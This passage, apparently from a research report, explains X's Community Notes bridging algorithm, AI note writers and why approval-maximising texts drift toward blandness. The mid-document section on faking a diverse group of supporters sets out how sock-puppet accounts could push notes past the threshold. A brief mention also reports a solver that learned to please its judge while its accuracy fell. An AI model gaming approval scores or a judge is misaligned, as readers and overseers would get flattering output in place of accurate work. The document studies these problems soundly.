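The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, so the program explains approval by viewpoint when it can. This matters most when only one side has rated a note. Suppose 1,000 raters at +1 all find a note helpful and nobody at −1 has rated it. Without penalties, any intercept and factor that add up to 1 would fit the ratings perfectly, so the ratings could not determine the score. With them, the factor is 0.81 and the intercept is 0.16, far too low for display. If both penalties were 0.03, the factor and intercept would each be 0.49, and X would display the note. Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty on intercepts because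 they considered displaying a poor note worse than missing a good one.

In the example with A and B, the penalty lowers both scores and narrows the gap between them from 0.10 to 0.07. Both sides like B equally, but because 80% of the raters are on one side, the program attributes a little of B's support to that side's viewpoint.

The penalty also holds down the scores of notes with few ratings, so a note that every rater finds helpful can stay hidden because too few people have rated it. In the formula above, the penalty counts once for every rating, but Selvam and colleagues report that the version X uses applies a fixed amount to each note, scaled to the average number of ratings per note, which was about 70 in their data. Suppose raters come equally from +1 and −1, all find a note helpful, and the other intercepts are zero. The note's score is then 0.28 after four ratings, 0.49 after ten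 and 0.90 after a hundred.

Two filters also affect whose agreement counts. In the 2022 version, the program fitted the model once, dropped raters whose early ratings had matched the outcome less than 66% of the time, and fitted it again. This filter and one on writers together removed about half of the ratings. The rater filter keeps out careless and hostile raters, but it can also exclude an honest person who often disagrees with the consensus. *Community Notes by X* objects that it makes raters both give their own opinion and predict everyone else's.

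The other choice is to give each rater only one factor. In 2022, a second factor barely improved the predictions. Selvam and colleagues warn that with more factors, the program might reward agreement between people who differ in their taste for humour or writing style. But with only one factor, the program gives no special credit for agreement on issues that divide people within each camp, such as the death penalty.

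### Whether displayed notes change beliefs and sharing

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, ran survey experiments with users who were not members of Birdwatch. Some respondents saw only a potentially misleading tweet, and others saw it with a note. In December 2021, in a sample of 7,387 people, notes selected by the model made respondents 41% less likely to agree with the tweet's main claim. Notes selected by the older rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful", reduced agreement by 22%.

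The December survey was also used to choose among several ranking methods, so the winner's result may have been partly luck. In a new survey of 15,935 people in April 2022, the reduction was 26%, with no statistically significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. Nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found the notes helpful. Approval was broad but uneven, though in December the model's notes had beaten those of the other methods by more among Republicans (about ten percentage points) than among Democrats (about three).

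The notes made no significant difference when the researchers asked respondents whether the tweet was accurate, instead of whether they agreed with its claim. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that many people accepted the correction but still felt that the tweet expressed a larger truth. If so, a note can settle the factual part of a dispute without changing readers' broader positions.

Twitter also ran a randomized trial on the platform, showing notes to some users and not to others. Those who could see a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites larger effects from later research, including a 46% drop in reposts once a note appears.

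### How many notes appear, and how soon

Most notes never reach the public. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) follows 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024, and X displayed 10.0% of them. Selvam and colleagues used data up to January 2025, in which 7.9% of 1.85 million notes had the label "helpful", 4.0% were "not helpful" and 88.1% still needed more ratings. About 60% of individual ratings in the same data were "helpful", so raters are not especially harsh.

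The share also varies by language. *Community Notes* (2025) compares languages and reports an average of 10.9% across those with more than 1,000 notes, but only 5.8% in Polish. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports a broad decline since May 2024 and suggests that writers may leave if the public never sees most of their notes.

Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, report that a note needs roughly ten ratings before it can become "helpful". In June 2026, 54% of the undecided notes had fewer, so opposed raters did not reject all of the nine notes in ten that failed to become "helpful". The shortage of ratings is getting worse. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), the number of submitted notes grew by 59% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%, so the total number of ratings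 barely changed.

Notes that succeed often arrive late. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) puts the median time from writing a note to its "helpful" label at 6.2 hours. The median time from a post's publication to its first helpful note is 15.3 hours, and the mean is 65.7. For health-related posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) gives a median of 10.4 hours until somebody writes a note and another 7.2 until the note gets a verdict. By then, many of the people who will ever see the post have probably seen it.

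Notes can also disappear after being displayed. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, 30.2% of displayed notes did. Buterin traced one such case, a critical note on a post by a Chinese government official, after people suspected that X's owner had intervened. Of the first 50 ratings, 40 were "helpful" and nine "not helpful", but later raters liked the note less. Enough of them objected to trigger a rule that raises the required score, and the program removed the note. The public data contained no sign of outside interference.

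Critics argue that requiring agreement between left and right is too strict when one side is spreading a falsehood. Buterin replies that it is better to leave ten misleading posts alone than to attach an unfair note to one, because trust from both camps is rare and easily lost. This is a reasonable policy for a label that millions of people see. It is a drawback if the score is used as a training reward, because the learner would get no clear verdict on about nine notes in ten.

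### Faking a diverse group of supporters

The program infers a rater's viewpoint only from past ratings, so people can fake one. Selvam and colleagues worked out how a group that controls several accounts could do this. Some of the accounts first rate existing notes as a person on the left would, and others as a person on the right would. Once the program has given the accounts suitably varied factors, they all rate the target note as helpful, and the program counts their ratings as agreement across a divide.

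To give an account a chosen factor, the attacker needs to know how to rate each existing note. Since X's data are public, Selvam and colleagues could train a small model to predict a note's intercept and factor from its text alone. They then simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 notes according to these predictions. The accounts' factors were spread between −0.4 and +0.4, which covers much of the range of real users.

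The researchers next calculated how many more ratings each real note less than two weeks old would need to score above 0.40. The table shows the share of notes that needed fewer than ten.

| Notes with a score below | Fake factors between −0.4 and +0.4 | Fake factors between −1 and +1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the "not helpful" threshold) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
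| 0.40 (every note below the display threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's main estimate is that an attacker could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold, but this assumes more extreme factors than the simulated accounts reached. With the factors they did reach, the estimate is 7.0%. The worst notes were safe from an attack this small, while notes already near the threshold were much more vulnerable. Selvam and colleagues estimate that the attack costs about $30 per note, nearly all of it for ten phone numbers at $3 a month each. Attackers can also use the method in reverse to remove a note that X is displaying.

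The analysis also found that, in this model, a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. Suppose all the existing raters are close to −0.5 and like the note, and a rater at −1 then rejects it. The best-fitting line rises steeply from 0 at −1 to 1 at −0.5 and, without the penalty, would reach 2 at the midpoint. The penalty keeps the score well below 2, but the score can still go up. The model in effect extrapolates that people further to the right would like the note even more, though none of them has rated it.

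X has since added a defence that Selvam and colleagues developed. X asks some contributors to rate particular notes, then recalculates each note's score from those requested ratings alone. If the new score differs too much from the ordinary one, X does not display the note. This makes manipulation harder because attackers cannot choose which notes X asks them to rate. If X asked 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts. That would raise the estimated cost to roughly $3,000, which would deter a hobbyist more than a government.

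Community Notes also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in the same way, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. The last safeguard does little against this attack, because the attack is designed to supply supporters on both sides. Selvam and colleagues studied only the core model, so their percentages don't estimate how often an attack on X would succeed. Real contributors would also see a bad note once X displayed it, and could vote it down again.

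### Supernotes

De, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, observed that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never got a displayed one. Some proposals were one-sided, and others each contained only part of the necessary context. The researchers therefore had a language model combine them into a new note, using a procedure much like the Habermas Machine's:

1. GPT-4o-mini reads the post and various subsets of the existing notes, and writes 100 candidates.
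2. A neural network predicts how randomly chosen raters would judge each candidate. It knows each rater's intercept and factor, and has learned from 2.1 million real ratings.
3. The Community Notes model turns the predicted ratings into a note intercept.
4. Filters remove candidates that contain opinion, biased language, new links or too many characters.
5. The system picks the remaining candidate with the highest predicted score.

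In a test on 100 posts, participants preferred the Supernote to the best existing note 75.2% of the time, without knowing which was which. The notes that went into the Supernotes all still needed more ratings, so the test did not compare Supernotes with notes that had already won broad approval. A second experiment compared Supernotes with summaries that the same language model wrote without the simulated raters, and participants found the Supernote more helpful 61.5% of the time. The improvement therefore comes partly from good writing and partly from selecting for predicted approval.

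### AI writers on X

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes that both people and language models write notes but only people rate them. The ratings then help train the models, a method the paper calls reinforcement learning from community feedback. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Members of the public can run an AI writer through a programming interface, and raters see its notes labelled as AI-generated.

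Soon after the launch, an analysis in the Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes the public saw each day. According to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, 27 AI accounts had enrolled by March 2026. In May, Indicator reported that a handful of bots were writing half of the notes. It criticised how much power this gave a few operators, whose systems also determine which topics and languages get attention.

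X now owns the largest AI writer, the Community Writer. Miller and colleagues measured its performance over four weeks in June 2026. It wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones, while using only 22% of all ratings. On posts where somebody else also proposed a note, the Community Writer proposed its note first 60% of the time. The number of notes X displays each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived.

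That rise is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes on X may have contributed. Miller and colleagues also found that 42% of posts with a displayed note had no human proposal. They take this as a sign that people saw the AI's note and felt no need for another, but some might have written one if the AI had not been first. Humans still cover many posts that AI writers don't, since another 30% of posts with displayed notes had no AI proposal.

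In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, outside researchers Li and Bakker (2026) compared an AI note writer with people in more detail. They ran the AI on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13.1% of the AI's notes and 18.0% of the human ones. The AI could start only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually appeared later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored higher than the human ones, 0.21 to 0.18.

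The paper concludes that the AI's notes got better ratings across the political spectrum. On a scale from 0 to 1, the advantage was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Raters more often praised the AI's sources and less often called its notes biased or argumentative. However, they also said more often that its notes were not needed (37% versus 26%), in many cases because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion.

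X has also tried letting people and AI write notes together. In Collaborative Notes, which began in February 2026, Grok, the company's language model, drafts a note and revises it in response to raters' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions up to early May. Revision raised the notes' scores, as the critiques did for the Habermas Machine, and suggestions that challenged a note's main claim were among the most useful. Yet only 1.8% of these notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones.

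The main obstacle was again a lack of ratings. Each revision counts as a new note and starts with no ratings. A group of five in a paid experiment will read a second draft, but only 41% of the volunteers who rated the first version of a note came back for the second. The median collaborative note had five raters. Those who took part were also more politically polarised than other raters, and suggestions from the most partisan among them led to smaller improvements.

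### Writing for the score

When people write notes without much idea of how others will rate them, the model only sorts what they have produced. A high score is then fairly good evidence that a note has some merit that both sides recognise. Human writers do learn what gets displayed, but slowly and from few examples. The Community Writer uses past ratings at almost every step:

1. One model predicts which posts could get a helpful note, and the system skips most of the others.
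2. Two language models draft notes. X has given one of them, a version of Grok, extra training on what raters found helpful before.
3. Another model picks the best of up to three drafts from each.
4. Several filters reject drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve.
5. After publication, a further model watches the early ratings and deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three.

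X's rules for AI writers also give them a reason to avoid any post on which agreement looks doubtful. The number of notes a writer may submit each day depends on its hit rate, which is the number of "helpful" notes minus the number of "not helpful" ones, divided by the total. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. This limit saves raters' time, which is scarce.

In June, the largest stream contained 682,889 candidate posts. The first model passed 116,649 of them, the system published notes on 8,981, and X displayed notes on 946. Of all the posts on which human writers earned a "helpful" label, 73.4% were in the stream and 55.8% were still there after the first model's selection. The model therefore discarded about a quarter of the posts in the stream on which people had written successful notes. A score that only ranks finished notes does not affect which subjects get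 one.

Optimising notes for the score also makes the score weaker evidence that a note deserves trust. If raters on both sides tend to trust a calm tone and a link to Reuters, a writer trained on their ratings will supply both, even when a note doesn't deserve that trust. Similarly, the solver in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment learned to please its judge while its accuracy fell. Community Notes is better protected than that experiment was, because real people with opposed rating histories make the final decision. They can reject a draft that exploits a quirk of the prediction models, but they cannot protect against a weakness they share.

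Some of what AI writers do to win approval is good. Li and Bakker's system was instructed to use sources from across the political spectrum, and it cited outlets with better records for factual reporting than human writers did. Raters also found less speculation in its notes. An open question for developers is how far such improvements continue once a system trains directly on the ratings, as X's version of Grok does.

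A less obvious risk is that AI-written notes could make the rater factors less reliable. The program learns who disagrees with whom from notes like A in the example, which one side likes and the other doesn't. It can't learn this from notes like B, which both sides rate alike. If AI writers filled the system with notes like B, the program would have less and less recent information about raters' viewpoints, and would be worse at distinguishing agreement between opponents from agreement among people who share a viewpoint. People still propose many of the notes, and nobody has reported such a decline. A developer who trained a model only on successful bridging texts would also have to collect ratings of divisive ones to estimate raters' viewpoints.

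The best way to check an optimised writer is to use a measure it was not trained to raise. The surveys of 2021 and 2022 provided one for human-written notes by asking whether readers still believed the misleading claim. Miller and colleagues count displayed notes, views and ratings, which all depend on the approval the Community Writer is built to win. Repeating the surveys with the Community Writer's notes would show whether readers learn as much from them as their scores suggest.

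## Why wide endorsement favours bland statements, and what counters it

A bland statement is one that people widely endorse because it commits them to little. The bridging objectives described so far measure approval but not how much a text commits its endorsers to, so a system that optimises for approval can score higher by writing texts that say less.

Suppose a model drafts this statement for a divided group: "The state should admit 100,000 immigrants a year, give nurses priority and charge employers a fee." The number puts off 15% of each side, the fee another 10% and the priority for nurses another 5%, which leaves 70% approval on both sides. Dropping the fee raises approval to 80%, and dropping the number as well raises it to 95%. If the model replaces all three commitments with a phrase about serving the whole country, approval reaches 100% because the statement no longer contains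 anything that either side objects to.

This calculation assumes that people approve of a text unless something in it gives them a reason not to. Commitments can also win support, as the fee might from someone who worries about wages. Cutting a commitment helps the model only if the commitment loses more approval than it wins. This is often true of the most disputed points, because what pleases one side annoys the other. Under the minimum, a clause that gains 20 points on one side and loses five on the other lowers the score if the second side was already less satisfied. The speed-limit statement from Bakker and colleagues' 2022 system, which left out the proposal for lower limits, fits this pattern.

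### A statement almost everyone approves of

The same thing happens if the model adds a fourth statement to P, Q and R, which 60 voters in group A and 40 in group B judged earlier. The new statement, V, reads "policy should be fair to everyone", and 90% of each group approve of it. The last two columns of the table correct for this with a content score between 0 and 1 for how much each statement commits its endorsers to.

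| Statement | Group A | Group B | Weighted mean | Product | Minimum | Content score | Minimum × content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Q | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.8 | **0.44** |
| R | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| V | 0.90 | 0.90 | **0.90** | **0.81** | **0.90** | 0.1 | 0.09 |

V has the highest mean, product and minimum, and it also wins under maximum equal approval. Like V, R has no gap between the groups, but both groups approve of V more, so R is no longer on the frontier. The formulas ranked P, Q and R differently, but they all rank V first, even though it is the only statement that gives a government no information.

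Ranked votes can reveal preferences that these approval rates hide. At least 23 of the 100 voters must prefer V to Q, because they approve of V and not of Q. The other 77 may all prefer Q, even those who also approve of V, so Q could win a head-to-head vote by as much as 77 to 23. The Habermas Machine asks people to rank its statements, which may be one reason outside readers found them more informative than the human mediators' statements. But ranking only helps if the voters want a definite answer.

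Multiplying the minimum by the content score makes Q the winner, with 0.44. A statement with no content then scores zero however popular it is, and so does a precise statement that one group unanimously rejects. V would need a content score of almost 0.5 to beat Q. The correction stops V from winning, but the developer still has to choose a formula, because multiplying the weighted mean by content instead makes P the winner, with 0.62.

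### Setting the content score

The person who sets the content score can also decide which group gets the statement it prefers. R has a content score of 0.5 in the table. If a scorer gave it 0.75, R would reach 0.45 and beat Q, so a statement that group B prefers would replace one that group A prefers. A scorer could defend either number, since people disagree about whether a compromise says less than the positions on either side of it.

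A language model could do the scoring cheaply, but a writer could learn to fool it. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested such ratings on 20 invented policies modelled on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Ten policies sounded vague, though simulated readers with opposed outlooks would apply them in the same way. The other ten sounded concrete and administrative but depended on a term that the readers understood differently. A language model asked to rate the policies' ambiguity put them in almost the reverse of the correct order, and did no better when told to imagine how people might disagree about applying them. A writer trained to satisfy this kind of rating would learn to add official-sounding criteria, whether or not they made the text less ambiguous.

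Dong and colleagues propose measuring ambiguity by what readers do with a text. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect realistic cases to which the policy might apply.
2. Ask a varied group of raters whether the policy permits each case and, separately, whether it prohibits it.
3. Give each rater's judgment a value. It is 1 if the policy permits the case, 0 if it prohibits it, and 0.5 if the rater answers "no" to both questions.
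4. Average the values for each case to get x, calculate 4x(1 − x), and average the results over all the cases.

If 27 of 30 raters think a policy permits a case and three think it prohibits it, x is 0.9 and the case scores 0.36. An even split scores 1, the maximum. The value of 0.5 covers policies that don't address a case. For example, a ban on using AI for homework does not clearly permit or prohibit a student using AI to quiz herself on the course. If every rater answers "no" to both questions, the case also scores 1, so a policy can count as ambiguous even when nobody disagrees.

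To try this with people, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university speech policies, ranging from a ban on inciting imminent lawless action to a declaration of commitment to truth. Thirty Americans, balanced by party, applied each policy to 20 real campus controversies. The researchers then had language models play the raters. The simulated scores had a moderate rank correlation with the human scores (0.48), well above that of a language model's direct ratings. On the referendum policies, the simulated raters correctly ranked the ten with agreed consequences as the least ambiguous. The researchers had designed that test to make direct ratings fail, and they accept that somebody could design another on which their own method would fail.

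If every rater thinks that a declaration of commitment to truth permits everything, x is 1 for every case and the formula gives the declaration a perfect ambiguity score of zero. A developer who used this measure to score content would also have to check that raters agree on some cases the statement rules out.

### Measurements of vagueness and support

Dong and colleagues expected vaguer texts to win wider support, because people can agree on a text and put off arguing about what it means. They tested this on four public Polis discussions, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. Each discussion had two opinion groups, and a statement's bridging score was the lower of the two groups' agreement rates. None of the four discussions showed a statistically significant link between ambiguity and bridging. No stable positive link appeared when they changed how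 much participation a statement needed to be included.

Dong and colleagues then looked at the Habermas Machine's statements on eight topics, about 70 per topic, using only groups that had begun with members on both sides. As statements became more ambiguous, the share of members who strongly agreed fell significantly, while slight agreement and neutral answers rose by a similar amount. The share who disagreed changed little, so vagueness weakened support without winning over many opponents. They suggest that a vague statement may fail to reassure either side about what would happen in practice.

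This result counts against a simple version of the argument about commitments. It also shows that a vote that treats "slightly agree" and "strongly agree" as the same approval misses most of the loss, which a seven-point average captures. Developers who want to discourage vagueness should therefore record how strongly people agree.

The evidence has limits, though. Simulated raters measured the ambiguity, and Dong and colleagues had validated those raters only on campus speech. The links are correlations, and differences in length or extreme language may have affected them. Most importantly, nobody had trained the writers to maximise support. The people on Polis wrote what they thought, and the Habermas Machine only chose among a few drafts. We therefore cannot tell from differences in vagueness between these texts what a writer trained to maximise support would do.

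Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put people under some of that pressure. An AI had interviewed 90 people in the United States about the minimum wage and about whether companies should favour domestic applicants. For each topic, 44 university students drafted a policy, and GPT-4.1 predicted from the transcripts how much each interviewee would support it. The students could revise their policies repeatedly, and those who gained the most support received a $50 bonus. Some could listen to clips of the interviewees explaining their views, while others saw only the distribution of predicted support.

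The researchers scored quality separately from support:

quality = validity × (specificity/3 + justification/2 + acknowledgement)/3

Validity is 1 for a genuine policy and 0 for an irrelevant text or an attempt to trick the model. Specificity is 0 for no clear stance, 1 for a general direction, 2 for a stated detail such as an amount, and 3 for several details that depend on one another. Justification, from 0 to 2, measures how completely the statement supports its conclusion with reasons. Acknowledgement is 1 if the statement engages with opposing views and 0 otherwise. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the statements after its scores closely matched those of two human coders on 12 pilot statements.

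Both groups of students raised predicted support from about 50% to between 70% and 75%. Those who heard the interviewees averaged 0.46 for quality and the others averaged 0.35, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Nearly all of the difference came from acknowledging other views (0.59 versus 0.31). Specificity was almost the same, at 1.68 and 1.57 out of 3. Predicted support was therefore a poor guide to the quality of what the students wrote.

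In interviews afterwards, one student who had seen only the distribution described making a statement neutral by adding "more and more words that kind of mask the meaning". A student who had heard the interviewees also found that saying less seemed to work better. Another added a subsidy for small businesses, and the predicted support hardly changed. If adding a commitment doesn't raise the approval a model predicts, a writer has no incentive to include it, even if real people would have welcomed it.

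In one counterexample from the interviews, a student who had heard worries about the pay of skilled workers proposed raising the general minimum wage and setting a higher one for first responders. The student made the policy more specific to meet an objection. Writers are more likely to find such solutions when they know why people object than when they see only a score, which mainly shows them which words to soften.

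These comments come from 12 interviews, and support was predicted rather than measured by people's votes. Ravi and colleagues acknowledge that their incentive worked against specificity. They suggest showing writers a quality score alongside predicted support, though they have not tested this. Their formula would also need to change before it could be used as a reward, because it averages its parts. A text that takes no clear stance, gives some reasons and acknowledges both sides scores 0.5, while a detailed policy that gives no reasons scores 0.33. Multiplying by specificity would prevent a text without a position from scoring well.

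### Shared positions and fair accounts

People can endorse a text because it states a position they hold, or because it describes their dispute fairly. An account of the death penalty might read: "Some people think a state must never kill a prisoner. Others think certain crimes deserve death, whatever the effect on the murder rate." Almost everyone on both sides might approve of this account, but it wouldn't settle whether a state should execute anyone. The balanced answers that did well with both liberals and conservatives in Stray and colleagues' study were mostly accounts of this kind.

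People may approve of a text because they support the policy in it or because it describes their view fairly, and a single approval rating doesn't separate these reasons. If a developer trains an AI writer on such ratings, the writer will tend to produce descriptions of people's views instead of policy positions, because neither side has to give anything up to approve a fair description. The developer can avoid this by asking "Do you support this policy?" about positions and "Does this describe your view fairly?" about descriptions, and by never ranking the two kinds of text against each other. The same system could write both. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* points out that designers could prompt the Habermas Machine to set out where people disagree instead of asking it for a consensus statement.

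A fair account of the disagreement is the right output when somebody else has the authority to decide. Voters preparing for a referendum on immigration, for example, need to know what divides the two sides, and they have reason to distrust a ready-made compromise from a machine. An account also suits a user who wants to understand a dispute, or a group that has found no option both sides accept but still has time to talk. It is the wrong output for a committee that must set next year's quota by Friday. If the committee cannot agree, a system that reports this is more useful than one that presents an account of the disagreement as a consensus.

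Accounts can be bland too. "There are strong feelings on both sides" is true of nearly every dispute. A useful account identifies the crux, the claim the disagreement depends on. In the death penalty example, the crux is whether any crime can justify killing a prisoner. Developers could test accounts with cases, much as Dong and colleagues test policies. Someone who has read a good account should be able to predict how each side would judge a particular prisoner's sentence.

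### Several specific statements under a word limit

Statements become bland partly because one text has to satisfy everybody. A 2024 project by Fish, Gölz and colleagues dropped that requirement. Its system used the views of several hundred participants to write five statements on how chatbots should adapt to individual users. Together, the statements were meant to represent the US population. The approach is called generative social choice because it uses a language model to generate the options and rules from voting theory to choose among them.

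Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, extended it with a system named PROSE, which works to a total word limit instead of a fixed number of statements. Everyone controls an equal share of the words. With 100 people and a limit of 200 words, 30 people who think alike control 60 words. The system fills the list as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes candidate statements of various lengths for clusters of people with similar views.
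2. GPT-4o predicts how highly each person would rate each candidate.
3. The system starts with the highest rating level and finds the candidate that most people would rate that highly. If those people control enough words to pay for it, the candidate joins the list.
4. The system treats as many of them as the statement's length requires as represented, and sets them aside.
5. When nobody can afford another statement at that level, the system lowers the level and continues until everyone is represented.

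These rules make it hard for V to crowd out other statements. Its six words would use up the shares of only three people out of 100, so the system would still have to represent the other 97. A longer platitude could use up more shares, but the system starts at the highest rating level, so a statement that people like only mildly is considered later. If vagueness mostly turns strong agreement into slight agreement, as Dong and colleagues found, specific statements will usually come first.

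The word limit also stops a list from exaggerating a small minority. If nine people in ten hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would suggest an even split. PROSE has to give the majority's opinion about nine tenths of the words.

Boehmer and colleagues tested PROSE on comments by 41 residents about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and on three sets of 80 drug reviews. They compared it with several alternatives, including a single prompt that gave GPT-4o all the comments and asked for a proportional list. The table shows the average rating, from 1 to 6, that people would give the statement meant to represent them, and how often the list underrepresented a group. To measure underrepresentation, the researchers counted how many of 100 other statements would have fit within some group's share of words and been rated higher by that group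 than what it got.

| Comments | Rating, PROSE | Rating, single prompt | Shortchanged, PROSE | Shortchanged, single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive, all ratings equally common | 3.42 | 2.76 | 19% | 65% |
| Contraceptive, mainly extreme ratings | 3.87 | 3.10 | 14% | 36% |
| Obesity drug | 3.39 | 2.75 | 10% | 39% |
| City improvements | 3.54 | 3.06 | 5% | 13% |

A version limited to five statements of any length produced lists two to three times as long, but its average ratings were lower on all four sets, apparently because five statements were too few to cover the range of opinions.

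The ratings came from GPT-4o, not from the people who wrote the comments. To keep the evaluation separate from PROSE's own predictions, Boehmer and colleagues had GPT-4o reason step by step when rating statements, which it did not do when choosing them. The two sets of predictions had a fairly low correlation, which makes the evaluation more independent but also raises doubts about how well either set reflects what the people wanted. Drug reviews are also easier material than a political dispute, because patients don't have to live by each other's opinions of a drug.

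A list like this also gives up on bridging, because each statement needs to please only the people it represents, and the statements may contradict one another. Chooi and colleagues contrast this with their own aim of finding a single statement that no minority would veto. The list is best understood as a fair account of the definite positions in a dispute. A committee can use it to see what people want and in what proportions, but the committee still has to choose.

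### Critiques and merging in stages

Letting people criticise a draft can make it more specific or less. One member might ask how many immigrants "a fair number" means, and another might ask the Habermas Machine to delete a specific number. Members preferred the statements it revised after their critiques, but Tessler and colleagues did not report whether those statements were more specific. A designer who wants specificity could ask each critic to name a case the draft doesn't settle, or reward an AI critic for pointing out vagueness.

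The problem probably gets worse as groups grow. Suppose each person independently has a 2% chance of rejecting a given commitment. A group of five would accept it unanimously about 90% of the time, a group of 100 about 13% of the time, and a group of 1,000 practically never. A system that seeks everyone's agreement would have to remove almost every commitment. An objective based on approval rates avoids this problem, because about 98% of a large group would still approve. But larger populations tend to contain more groups with distinct objections, and if the score is the lowest approval rate among the groups, any one of them can lower it.

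The Habermas Machine's developers hope to avoid this with a layered procedure that merges the views of 1,000 residents in three stages, starting with 100 tables of ten. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* presents the procedure partly as a way for people to check the machine's work. Ten residents can tell whether a statement reflects what they wrote, which would be hard to check against a thousand opinions at once. If a commitment is dropped, people can use the record to find the stage where it happened.

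Recording which commitments are lost does not prevent the loss. If each of the three mergers kept 70% of the commitments in the statements below it, about a third would survive to the end. Minorities could also lose influence. If the organisers filled the tables at random from a population that is 60% group A and 40% group B, group A would have a majority at about 63 of the 100 tables and group B at about 17, and the other 20 would be evenly split. If each table's statement followed its majority, group B would enter the next stage with 17 tables instead of a proportional 40, and would almost never have a majority in a cluster of ten tables. Requiring both sides at every table to endorse the statement would protect group B but bring back the pressure to write bland statements. A trial could measure both specificity and endorsement at each stage.

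### The defence of thin agreement

Some political and legal theorists argue that agreement can be valuable even when it leaves much unsettled. Sunstein (1995) writes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on narrow reasons for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they turn to a more specific question. Sunstein sees such agreements as an important source of social stability and a way for people with different outlooks to show one another respect.

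This defence does not extend to V. People agree on fairness in the abstract but would start to argue as soon as somebody applied it. An agreement in Sunstein's sense is the opposite, with specific consequences but few stated reasons. An example might be that a state should not execute anyone convicted on the word of a single witness. An opponent of the death penalty can accept that because it prevents some executions, and a supporter because it prevents mistakes. A content score should reward such an agreement, but Agora's formula gives a third of the marks for justification, and asking for full reasons could break up an agreement that depends on leaving them out. That is a reason not to copy the formula unchanged.

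Rawls (1987) defends a different kind of agreement in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*. He asks how a constitutional democracy can remain stable across generations when its citizens hold different moral and religious views. In an overlapping consensus, citizens accept the same political conception of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own wider beliefs. Rawls contrasts this with a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement that rests only on individual or group interests and lasts only while circumstances happen to favour it.

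Both sides may endorse a statement on immigration because each sees its own principles in it, or because each expects to win the argument over how to apply it. In the second case, support will collapse once somebody applies the statement. A high approval score doesn't show which reason people had. A developer could try to tell by asking them why they endorse the statement, and by asking again after they have seen what it implies in particular cases.

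In *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus* (1989), Rawls answers the worry that an overlapping consensus is "political" in the wrong way, a compromise fitted to whatever views happen to be influential. He replies that one should first work out a conception of justice from ideas implicit in a democratic society, and only then ask whether people with different outlooks can support it. A system that searches for the text that gets the most approval reverses this order. Citizens who accept Rawls's conception also agree on definite content, including basic liberties that a government may not trade away.

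Vague wording has some legitimate uses. Dong and colleagues note that it can let a law adapt to technologies its drafters did not foresee, and let politicians who share a goal put off arguing about the details. But someone eventually has to decide the cases it leaves open, which gives that person more power. For this reason, American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid. In 1995, Quebec came within about a percentage point of voting for sovereignty on a question that left real doubt about what a "yes" would have authorised. Canada later passed a law that lets its House of Commons judge, before the vote, whether such a question is clear enough.

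When the text is a set of principles for an AI system, the AI may decide how to apply them. Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Clifford and colleagues, in which different models applying the same written principles reached the same judgment only 73% of the time.

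## When wide agreement is wrong, forced or manipulated

A statement can be specific, win high approval from both sides of a dispute and still be false or unjust. Both sides may have made the same mistake, or both may gain from an arrangement that harms people nobody consulted.

### Shared errors and absent people

Agreement between opponents is good evidence that a statement is true when they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose a model writes 100 true and 100 false statements about the effects of immigration. Group A accepts 90 of the true ones and 30 of the false ones, so 75% of what it accepts is true. Group B is equally accurate. If B's mistakes are unrelated to A's, both groups will accept about 81 true statements and nine false ones, so 90% of the statements they agree on will be true. If B makes exactly the same mistakes as A, they will agree on 90 true statements and 30 false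 ones, so B's approval adds nothing and the share that is true stays at 75%.

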